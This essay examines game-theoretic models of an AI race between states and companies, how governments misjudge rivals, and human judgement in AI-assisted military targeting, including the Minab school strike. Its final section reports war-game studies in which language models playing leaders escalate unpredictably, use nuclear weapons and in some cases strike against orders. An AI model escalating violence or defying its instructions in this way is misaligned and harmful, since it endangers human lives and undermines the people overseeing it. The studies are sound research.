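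If advanced AI would give the winner decisive power, losing control of it would also be worse, because the escaped system would be stronger than any army. Losing control would probably be more likely too, because a single state could pull decisively ahead only if AI improved very fast, which would leave little time to develop methods of control. Even if the state kept control, the few people directing the project would have overwhelming power and might no longer answer to voters or courts.

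Katzke and Futerman admit that a state could still choose to race. In their example, the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build it, which it considers equally disastrous. Racing then looks safer, but this comparison leaves out war. If racing also carried a risk of more than about 11 per cent of an equally disastrous war, holding back would be better. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project below 10 per cent would also make holding back better, even for a state that considered only its own interests.

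They conclude that the states are in a trust game and that checks on each other's compliance need not be perfect. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for a mutual race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, restraint is worth 10p and racing is worth 1 + p, so restraint is the better choice once p exceeds about 11 per cent. This threshold is low because the payoff of 10 assumes that mutual restraint is far better than racing alone. They also suggest that two states might trust each other merely by showing that they are rational. That seems wrong, because in a trust game rational states that expect a race will race.

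Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs in three steps. The numbers show only the order in which a state ranks the outcomes:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The view of those who favour racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
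| After doubting that the winner would dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After counting the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Alignment research alone would not prevent some of the dangers they count, such as nuclear instability, misuse and a gradual transfer of power to machines. They also answer the claim that alignment research needs rapid AI progress. If development is twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. Passing laws and negotiating with rivals also take time, and better AI can speed these up only so much.

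This first revision makes a mutual race worse but does not remove the dilemma, since a state still does better by racing alone than under mutual restraint. Warning only of how badly a race would end therefore gives neither state a reason to stop. The revision arguably overstates the payoff from racing alone, because a state that does so also cuts its own safety and should lose some value too.

The second revision removes a state's temptation to race while its rival holds back. One generation's lead may not be enough to dominate a rival, and a longer lead is difficult to hold when states can steal models or sabotage each other's projects. Military strength also depends on producing weapons in large numbers, which better software does not immediately make possible.

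Only the last revision turns the dilemma into a trust game, in which a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival will too. This revision is also the easiest to dispute, because it raises the payoff for cooperation from 3 to 5 on the assumption that cooperation actually reduces the risks. A critic who thinks such cooperation is impossible will change the payoff back to 3.

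Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They reply that no state is certain to race, and that if one state races, the other becomes more likely to. This does not settle whether China is racing now, but it is persuasive up to a point. Advocates of racing tend to treat the rival's choice as fixed, even though an American plan with "Winning the Race" in its title could influence what Chinese officials decide. The reply is weaker once a race is well under way, because a state that stops then may be too late to change its rival's mind.

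### Companies as separate racers

In these arguments the United States is a single player, but American AI companies are also racing each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three of them as AI goes from automating the work of software engineers to surpassing human scientists. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for making its models more capable. A catastrophe at any one company would destroy the value of all three.

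Speed endangers everyone, but each company counts only its own share of the loss. It will accept another month of delay only if that lowers the accumulated hazard, which for small values is close to the probability of catastrophe, by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's odds of winning, and π is the winner's prize as a share of the industry's total value. With three companies, r at 0.25 per cent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the threshold is 0.75 + 7.5, or 8.25 per cent. Under a rule binding all three, the delay would be worthwhile for a reduction of only 0.25 per cent, because delaying all of them would not change who wins.

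In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule they take 69 months, and the chance is 6 per cent. If only one company adopts the slower pace, the others cut the share of compute they devote to capability only from 50 to 35 per cent. The risk then falls to 57 per cent, a reduction about a quarter as large as under the common rule. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai attributes similar reasoning to Anthropic, which wants any pause to cover leading developers in several countries and to depend on verification.

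These figures describe a scenario. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from the AI Futures Project and set κ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on capability. The common rule would cut that share to 0.06 per cent, nearly halting capability work. If full-speed development carried a 25 per cent risk instead, the common rule would still lower it to about 4 per cent.

The model also suggests a limit to what safety audits can do. When Gan raises the share of compute used for safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the risk falls only from 75 to 54 per cent, because safer companies find it worthwhile to race faster. On 29 September 2026 six American AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement to adopt internal controls and outside audits, but it does not limit how fast they develop AI.

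Companies might also restrain themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that care only about profit always race when the risk of disaster is low. At moderate risk they may either race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high risk only restraint is stable. These firms may accept a level of risk that alarms everyone else. If their profits grow by 20 per cent a year when both race and by 10 per cent when both keep to the safe pace, they earn more in the long run by racing unless the yearly risk of disaster exceeds about 10 per cent. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so anyone else who would die in it has reason to want a lower limit.

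A government can impose a common rule that companies could not keep on their own, and some of the people it would bind have asked the government to act. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to prepare for an internationally coordinated slowing of automated AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several competitors expressed support. Critics warn that government limits could mainly protect the profits of the leading companies. A rule agreed among competitors could also conflict with antitrust law.

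### Testing the remaining assumptions

Governments, like industries, contain people with competing interests. Roussel and colleagues note that an American president's party also has to win the next election, and may prefer a quick success to a pause whose benefits arrive after it has left office. Companies can also influence the choice. OpenAI has told the US government that certain regulations would damage the country's chances against China. An analyst should therefore ask, before using a two-state model, who inside each state would gain from a race and whether they could block a pause.

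The models also assume a single prize and a race that ends when someone wins it, but a losing state may go on to build its own system. If each of two racers runs an independent 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the total is about 28 per cent, nearly twice the risk in the payoff table for a mutual race. If the prize comes in stages, a state that falls behind at one stage can recover at the next, so it has less reason to take risks at the first. With a winner's advantage of 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds in the illustration fall from 1.96 and 21.7 to about 1.1 and 14.9.

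Perhaps the least realistic assumption is that each state knows how the other weighs the outcomes. Suppose A rates the harm from losing control at 5, and so would pause if it were at least 38 per cent sure that B would too. But A thinks there is only a 30 per cent chance that B rates the harm as highly, and a 70 per cent chance that B rates it at 1 and will race whatever A does. A therefore races. If B reasons the same way about A, both race, even though both rate the harm at 5 and would have kept to a mutual pause.

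## Judging what a rival state intends and can do

Both states in that example race because each underestimates how much the other worries about losing control. A government can also make the opposite mistake and trust a rival that is cheating. Its analysts have to estimate what the rival can build and is trying to build, usually from evidence that fits several explanations.

### How governments misread each other

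In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis used psychological experiments and diplomatic history to explain why leaders misjudge other states. Leaders fit new information to what they already believe. Jervis did not think this foolish, since people need a theory to interpret ambiguous evidence. But people tend to notice that evidence fits their own view and overlook that it fits other views just as well, so they grow more confident without good reason.

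Leaders also tend to see a rival as more unified and more hostile than it is. A quarrel between ministries or a local official's blunder can look from abroad like part of a plan. And leaders who mean no harm assume that the rival knows this. In the autumn of 1950, as American-led forces advanced through North Korea towards the Chinese border, President Truman and his secretary of state, Dean Acheson, believed the Chinese government understood that they meant China no harm. But China sent hundreds of thousands of troops into Korea to stop the advance.

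Jervis contrasted two theories of how such conflicts grow. In the spiral model, the conflict grows out of a security dilemma and threats make it worse, as many historians think happened before the First World War. In the deterrence model, the rival is an aggressor, and concessions persuade it that it can take more, as they persuaded Hitler in the 1930s. The models imply opposite policies, because reassurance calms a frightened rival but encourages an aggressive one, while firmness restrains an aggressive rival but alarms a frightened one.

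Jervis thought that neither model was right in general, because which one applies depends on what the rival wants. He advised leaders to look for policies that work well if they have judged the rival correctly and do tolerable harm if they have misjudged it. For AI, one such policy is for a country to strengthen the defences of its own computer networks, which helps against an aggressor and gives a nervous rival little to fear.

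American controls on chip exports are harder to judge. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that the controls had slowed Chinese AI in the near term, which supporters of firmness can cite. But Chan also said the controls had pushed Beijing to make chip self-sufficiency a priority, a reaction that believers in the spiral model can cite as evidence for their view.

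### Why rational leaders may still fight

James Fearon asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why states would fight even if their leaders made none of these errors. War is costly, so both sides would usually prefer some settlement to fighting. Suppose that A and B dispute something worth 100 to each, that A would win a war 60 per cent of the time, and that fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 60 − 10, or 50, to A and 40 − 10, or 30, to B. Any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70 is better for both than war.

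Now suppose that A has a secret cyber weapon that raises its chance of winning to 85 per cent. War is then worth 75 to A, but B doesn't know about the weapon and will still concede no more than 70. A could tell B, but a state without such a weapon would make the same claim to get a better deal. A cannot prove the claim without revealing the weakness that the weapon exploits, which B would repair. So two rational states may fight because one has private information and both have reasons to bluff.

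AI could make states misjudge their rivals' capabilities more often. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a rival's hackers had already compromised its systems, and that both sides might go to war expecting to win.

### One threat exaggerated and another missed

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. Its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. American analysts could see little of the country, so they relied heavily on guesses about what those factories could produce. In August 1960 the CIA expected the Soviet Union to have about 150 intercontinental missiles by the middle of 1961, while the Air Force expected 200 and the Army and Navy expected 50. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president that year on closing the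 "missile gap". By September 1961, photographs from the first spy satellites had brought the estimate down to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably about four, and the United States was well ahead.

The Air Force wanted more missiles of its own and gave the highest estimate of Soviet missiles. Analysts who found few Soviet launchers could suppose that others were hidden. Khrushchev's weakness gave him the reason to bluff that Fearon describes, but Americans believed the bluff, and Kennedy enlarged the American missile force. The real gap favoured America and was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

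Western governments underestimated the Soviet germ weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans such weapons, and then greatly expanded its programme. Much of the work went on in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation with tens of thousands of staff. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected a leak, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. The West learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

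The laboratories and fermentation tanks used for Soviet germ weapons could also make vaccines, and the Biological Weapons Convention provided no inspections. The United States had given up its own germ weapons in 1969, partly because its officials saw little military use for them. That probably contributed to its misreading of the Soviet programme by making it harder to believe that Soviet officials wanted such weapons. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, misread the United States in turn. He recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in a secret American programme until he toured American sites in December 1991.

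Being more suspicious in general would have helped with the germ weapons but made the missile estimates worse, and being more trusting would have done the reverse.

### Why AI is harder to count than missiles

Satellites could settle the missile question because a launcher is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A satellite can also photograph a data centre, but the picture won't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. A model is a set of files that people can copy, steal or keep secret. Outsiders can test the models a rival releases but not the better ones it may be holding back.

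Even the released models are hard to compare. In a clip that opens Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, President Trump says the United States leads China "by a lot". China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record, while Chan told Congress that Chinese models were several months or more behind. These two estimates could both be right, because when the best models score close to the maximum on a test, a few points can represent many months of work. Rendall and colleagues add that assessments of AI ability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments looking at the same models could disagree about who is ahead.

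Counting a rival's chips is not enough to estimate its computing power, because developers differ in how much they get from each chip. Chan describes how the chip shortage has pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently, for example by activating only part of a model for each word or by storing its numbers less precisely. Suppose an analyst knows that a rival has between 200,000 and 400,000 advanced chips, and thinks that the rival uses them anywhere from half to twice as efficiently as domestic developers do. The rival's effective computing power could then equal that of anywhere from 100,000 to 800,000 chips used by domestic developers. Even if the analyst knew the exact number of chips, the estimate would still span a fourfold range.

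### Does China seek superintelligence?

China's intentions depend partly on whether its leaders believe that whoever builds superintelligence first would dominate the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the "dominance doctrine". Leaders who instead see AI as a powerful industrial technology have reason to compete hard, but would not expect a decisive advantage from being first.

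Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the researcher Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China was not racing to artificial general intelligence (AGI). They found that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent, and that its leaders had not made it a national priority. Elsewhere, Ó hÉigeartaigh has called the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence a fiction "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, largely agreed in October 2026. Johnson (2025) disagrees, arguing in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* that the Communist Party pursues both AGI and the wide use of AI as parts of one project.

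Johnson relies mostly on official plans. The government's 2017 AI plan includes general AI as a research topic, and in 2023 the city of Beijing adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI". In April 2025 Xi Jinping urged the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. But Xi did not mention AGI, and Johnson later translates the same phrase without the word "decisive". The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal. The August 2025 "AI+" plan, which Johnson treats as confirmation, sets milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035 and is mostly about using AI in industry, science and public services. A government that wanted only a richer and more closely managed country could have written much the same plan.

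Spending suggests that China is not racing, though it is weaker evidence than it seems. Alibaba's $53 billion over three years is about $18 billion a year. Chan reports that the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone, an average of more than $160 billion each. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a state project large enough to close such a gap. But Chinese companies have less capital and cannot buy enough advanced chips, so they would spend far less whatever China's leaders wanted, which makes the figures better evidence of what China can do than of what it intends.

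Chan thinks China does have something like a Manhattan Project, but for making chips. Domestic suppliers had nearly 41 per cent of the Chinese market for AI chips in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90 per cent before 2023. Chinese firms still struggle to make the most advanced chips in quantity because the United States and its allies deny them the best chipmaking machines. The programme is weak evidence that China plans to race, since any country whose main supplier had cut it off would want its own chips. It matters more as a warning, because a China with plenty of chips could start racing soon after its leaders decided to.

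The best evidence for a race comes from the companies, such as Alibaba, which plans to build superintelligence. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reports that by June 2026 Chinese developers were trying to catch up with American work on AI that improves itself. In November, jacquesthibs (2026) reported in *Trump on superintelligence* that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", but had the impression that Chinese companies believe in AGI more than in superintelligence. The economist Martin Chorzempa told Thompson (2026), for *How China Thinks About AI*, that Chinese companies take AGI more seriously than most specialists think, though he called himself an outlier.

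A company's aims are only indirect evidence of the state's. The South China Morning Post reported that Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, put about 20 billion yuan (nearly $3 billion) of his own money into the company's latest funding round. He repeatedly told investors that he remained committed to AGI. The size of his investment suggests he was sincere, though it also kept him in control of the company. A state investment fund that some had expected to lead the round did not do so, which is mild evidence against a state takeover of the project. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* portrays Liang as highly unusual among Chinese technology leaders, so his aims are a poor guide to theirs.

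Official Chinese statements on advanced AI vary so much that an observer who assumes a single plan behind them can find support for almost any plan. In a February interview in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences argued for putting safety before superintelligence. In May the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Yu's *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局* (2026), an article on AI competition that repeats Xi's view of faster AI development as a strategic question. In September China dismissed American warnings of human extinction as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Two months later *Qiushi* warned that an "intelligence explosion" could produce AI that threatens human survival, though it did not call for a slowdown.

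China's leaders were probably not running a crash programme for superintelligence in late 2026, but several Chinese companies were clearly trying to build AGI. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke's argument therefore holds up better for the state than for the companies. Rendall and colleagues limit their claim to how China talks and behaves "in public". That qualification matters because a state can hide a weapons programme, as the Soviet Union did with its germ weapons.

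### How American intentions look from Beijing

A Chinese analyst has more alarming public evidence to work with, beginning with the AI Action Plan. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a House Republican who said that "we are in an arms race with China", and similar language from senators of both parties. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued that democracies must develop AGI before authoritarian states do. According to Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America loses AI to China, it is all over. Sheehan told Thompson that specialists in nuclear security find this hard to accept.

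Much of the $650 billion reflects competition between American companies, and some of the language is lobbying, though an analyst could easily mistake all this for a single national plan. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have used the Chinese threat to argue for looser rules and military contracts. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* calls the evidence behind the congressional commission's proposed AGI programme "threadbare". A company's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but the claim may still be true.

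American policy has also been inconsistent. The government has let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States has not fully committed to a race. In November 2026 Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

### Weighing the evidence

An analyst can begin by listing the possible explanations for a rival's actions. A large new data centre might belong to a secret state programme to build superintelligence, serve a cloud company's customers, or exist because a local government wanted investment.

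The next step is to estimate how likely the evidence would be under each explanation. Suppose an analyst puts the chance of a secret crash programme at 30 per cent before seeing the data centre. Such a building is 90 per cent likely if there is a programme and 60 per cent likely if there is not. The chance of a programme and a data centre together is 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.27. The chance of a data centre without a programme is 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42. The chance of a programme, given the data centre, is therefore 0.27/(0.27 + 0.42), or about 39 per cent.

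An analyst who asks only whether the building fits a crash programme will see the 90 per cent and may feel sure. The 60 per cent matters just as much. Other kinds of evidence would change the estimate far more, as these illustrative figures show:

| Evidence | Likelihood with a secret programme | Likelihood without one | Chance of a programme, starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large new data centre | 90% | 60% | 39% |
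| Leading researchers stop publishing | 40% | 5% | 77% |
| The best developer keeps releasing its top models | 20% | 70% | 11% |

The second row has a precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. On the third row, DeepSeek is likely to keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. But a secret programme could leave DeepSeek alone and use other people, so the analyst should not set the 20 per cent figure too low.

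Analysts can become overconfident if they count repeated evidence of the same kind as independent. If ten data centres each counted as separate evidence, the estimated chance of a programme would rise from 30 to 96 per cent. But one boom in demand for AI could produce all ten, in which case the last nine add very little. Analysts can also weigh the same evidence correctly and still disagree, because they started from different estimates. A single data centre takes a trusting analyst from 10 to 14 per cent and a suspicious one from 60 to 69.

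Writing down the alternatives does not guarantee a better answer. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (*Boosting Intelligence Analysts' Judgment Accuracy*, 2018) tested a method that intelligence agencies teach for comparing rival explanations. Analysts who used it were slightly less accurate than colleagues who used no set method. Adjusting each analyst's probabilities to add up to 100 per cent and then averaging across analysts cut errors by 61 per cent. This is another reason for analysts to write down their estimates before discussing them.

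Someone should also argue the case as the rival would see it, including how the home country's actions look from abroad. It helps if that person believes the case. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers found in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001) that groups produced more and better solutions when a member really disagreed than when one only played devil's advocate. A government can also choose the wrong dissenters. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside hawks, known as Team B, reassess Soviet intentions. The panel found no evidence that the Soviet Union could detect submarines without using sound, yet suggested that such a system might already be in service unnoticed.

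Finally, the analyst should look for signals that a deceiver would be reluctant to send. A government hiding a crash programme can praise AI safety almost as easily as an honest one. If such a speech is 80 per cent likely from an honest government and 70 per cent likely from a deceiver, it lowers the estimated chance of deception only from 30 to 27 per cent. Admitting foreign inspectors to the largest data centres might be 20 per cent likely from an honest government and 1 per cent likely from a deceiver, and would lower the estimate from 30 to about 2 per cent. A deceiver would also be fairly reluctant to make the American chip sales, since a government set on keeping a decisive lead would hardly want its rival to have the chips.

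Even a sound estimate of a rival state's intentions needs a set date for review. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) divides Chinese AI policy since 2017 into four periods: light regulation, a crackdown on technology companies from 2020, looser policy from 2022, and unsettled policy since DeepSeek's breakthrough in early 2025. A correct estimate of Beijing's intentions in 2019 would have been out of date within about a year.

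## Keeping human judgement in military decisions that use AI

In a crisis, a government may have only minutes to judge what a rival is doing, and AI increasingly selects the evidence that reaches its officers. Intelligence staff use AI to search satellite images and intercepted messages, targeting staff use it to turn the results into lists of targets, and commanders can use it to compare plans. This can reduce hours of work to minutes. Decision-makers could use the time saved to think, but a military that fears a faster enemy will be tempted to act sooner instead.

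Twenty people using the Maven Smart System, which Palantir supplies to the US military, matched the targeting performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds on average, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, 2026). If ten officers were approving targets at any one time, each had about 14 minutes per target. Planners usually choose fixed targets in advance, so some officers may have had much longer.

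An officer can approve a target without exercising any judgement about it. Judgement requires time, some evidence from outside the AI system, and real freedom to refuse. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 targets, 20 of them wrong. Officers who check every target and catch 80 per cent of the errors will approve four wrong targets. If they approve targets unchecked because they only have time to check a tenth of them, they will approve about 18 wrong ones.

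An organisation's rules can also leave the approving officer little to judge. Early press reports said that Israeli officers in Gaza had only seconds to approve targets suggested by an AI system called Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think those reports were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had decided to accept. If so, commanders made the most important decision before any officer saw a target's name.

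### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. People may act on a false alert, or fail to act because no alert came. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen, partly because the batteries' automated systems misidentified the aircraft and the crews were used to relying on those systems.

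The opposite error, algorithm aversion, can be just as deadly. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew, under great stress, believed a fighter was diving towards them.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. The researchers asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice from what they were told was either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether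 the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as well tested.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for people who knew least about AI, 25 per cent for those who knew a moderate amount and 16 per cent for those who knew most. Moderate knowledge of AI seems to make people more likely to defer to it. But these figures include changes from wrong answers to right ones, so they measure reliance on advice in general, not just automation bias.

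Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring the bias itself when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, where a careful person could see the right answer. Cadets wrongly followed the AI in 3.9 per cent of the rounds and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it in an estimated 8 per cent or so of rounds and civilians in about 18 per cent, after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task. However, cadets rejected correct advice as often as the civilians did, in about 44 per cent of the rounds.

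Military training may explain the cadets' advantage, but the study cannot show that it does, because the cadets were also volunteers, took the test three years after the civilians and knew more about AI. The task may also understate the problem, because everyone had to give an answer before seeing the machine's. An officer approving a target usually sees the machine's answer first and has no earlier judgement to defend.

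Better machines will not necessarily prevent these errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more of them with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in the Iranian town of Minab. A UN mission counted 157 dead, and Bloomberg reported that at least 123 children were killed. In September, citing officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, Bloomberg reported that the review blamed the strike on old intelligence, out-of-date satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* cites Bloomberg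 as reporting that Maven had recommended the site as a target. Newsweek also describes warnings that went unheeded.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. In June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

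Only the Pentagon can settle most of this, and it had not released the findings of its investigation by 26 November. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that the investigation began in March and that investigators interviewed service members involved. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Some accounts have claimed more than the evidence supports. Erfan (2026) summarised Bloomberg's report under the title *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, although Bloomberg's sources had named AI as one cause among several.

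The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would not show that the person exercised judgement. If the machine and the officer relied on the same old images, the officer's check would have confirmed the mistake. This would be a common-cause failure, and adding another officer with the same images would not have helped. A recent photograph or a call to an analyst who knew the town might have helped.

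### The false alarms of 1979 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command in Colorado, showed a large Soviet missile attack. American missile crews went on higher alert, fighters took off, and the president's emergency command aircraft took off without him. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and learned within minutes that none had detected a launch. Test data simulating an attack had reached the live displays.

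*The Dead Hand* (David Hoffman, 2009) describes a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983. Relations with the United States were very tense, and the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner three weeks earlier. A new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable. Staff watching the satellite's pictures could see no launch, and any missiles would still have been too far away for Soviet radar to detect. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm, because he did not trust the new system and reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with five missiles. The satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for rocket flames.

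Luck contributed more in 1983 than in 1979. Petrov was an engineer who knew the system's weaknesses, and he later said that a colleague with a more military training might have reported an attack. He was also lucky in the kind of error the machine made. If the sunlight had looked like hundreds of missiles, his argument would have pointed towards a real attack. The false attack of 1979 was a large one, so Petrov's reasoning would have failed there, but checking the radars worked. (Petrov could not launch anything himself, and his superiors might have waited for the radars too, so it is uncertain how close the world came to war.)

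### What a warning means

As with the alerts in hacking tests, most warnings of a very rare event are false even when the warning system is good. Suppose the chance of a nuclear attack on a given day is 1 in 100,000, and a warning system detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In ten million days there would be 100 attacks, of which the system would detect 99, and about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of about 10,100 warnings, or roughly 1 per cent, would be real.

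The answer is sensitive to the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| No change | 1% |
| False alarms fall to one day in 10,000 | 9% |
| The chance of attack that day is 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor also reports an attack | 91% |
| The second sensor also reports one, but repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms | 2% |

Even if the machine were ten times better, its warnings would still be much more likely to be false than true. A second sensor helps far more, but only if its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. AI could unintentionally remove that independence if one model combines the satellite and radar data and gives officers a single conclusion. A fault in the model would then affect how both sets of data are interpreted, and the officers may have no separate radar report to consult.

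The third row shows why misperception is so dangerous in a crisis, since a government that already expects an attack has more reason to believe a warning. The error rates are also uncertain, because no country has launched a nuclear missile attack on another, and developers would have to train and test a warning model largely on simulated attacks.

### War games with language models

Researchers have begun to test how language models behave in crises by having them play national leaders. An early and influential study was *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024). In each simulation, one model played all eight imaginary countries, choosing from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in scenarios that began with peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. All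 five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) cites similar results for twelve newer models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against orders.

Those results depend partly on the instructions. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model and added fewer than 50 words telling it to think about ways to de-escalate. Its average escalation score fell by 57 per cent, from 6.37 to 2.76, and it stopped using nuclear weapons. They conclude that calls to restrict such models are premature. But if such a short instruction can reduce escalation, a different one might increase it, and an officer in a crisis may not word instructions carefully.

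Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The game occasionally replaced a choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and only the side that had the accident knew. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of games. The models differed in how far they went:

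| Share of its games in which each model reached this level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

Each model played only 14 times, counting both sides when it played itself, so the last row represents one case for Gemini and two for GPT-5.2. Gemini chose all-out war. According to Payne's main account, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level both times and a simulated accident raised it to the maximum, though some of the paper's notes describe the rise to the maximum as deliberate.

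GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A test without time pressure would have made it look much safer than it proved to be. None of the models ever chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. Kennedy helped to end the Cuban missile crisis with a concession when he secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

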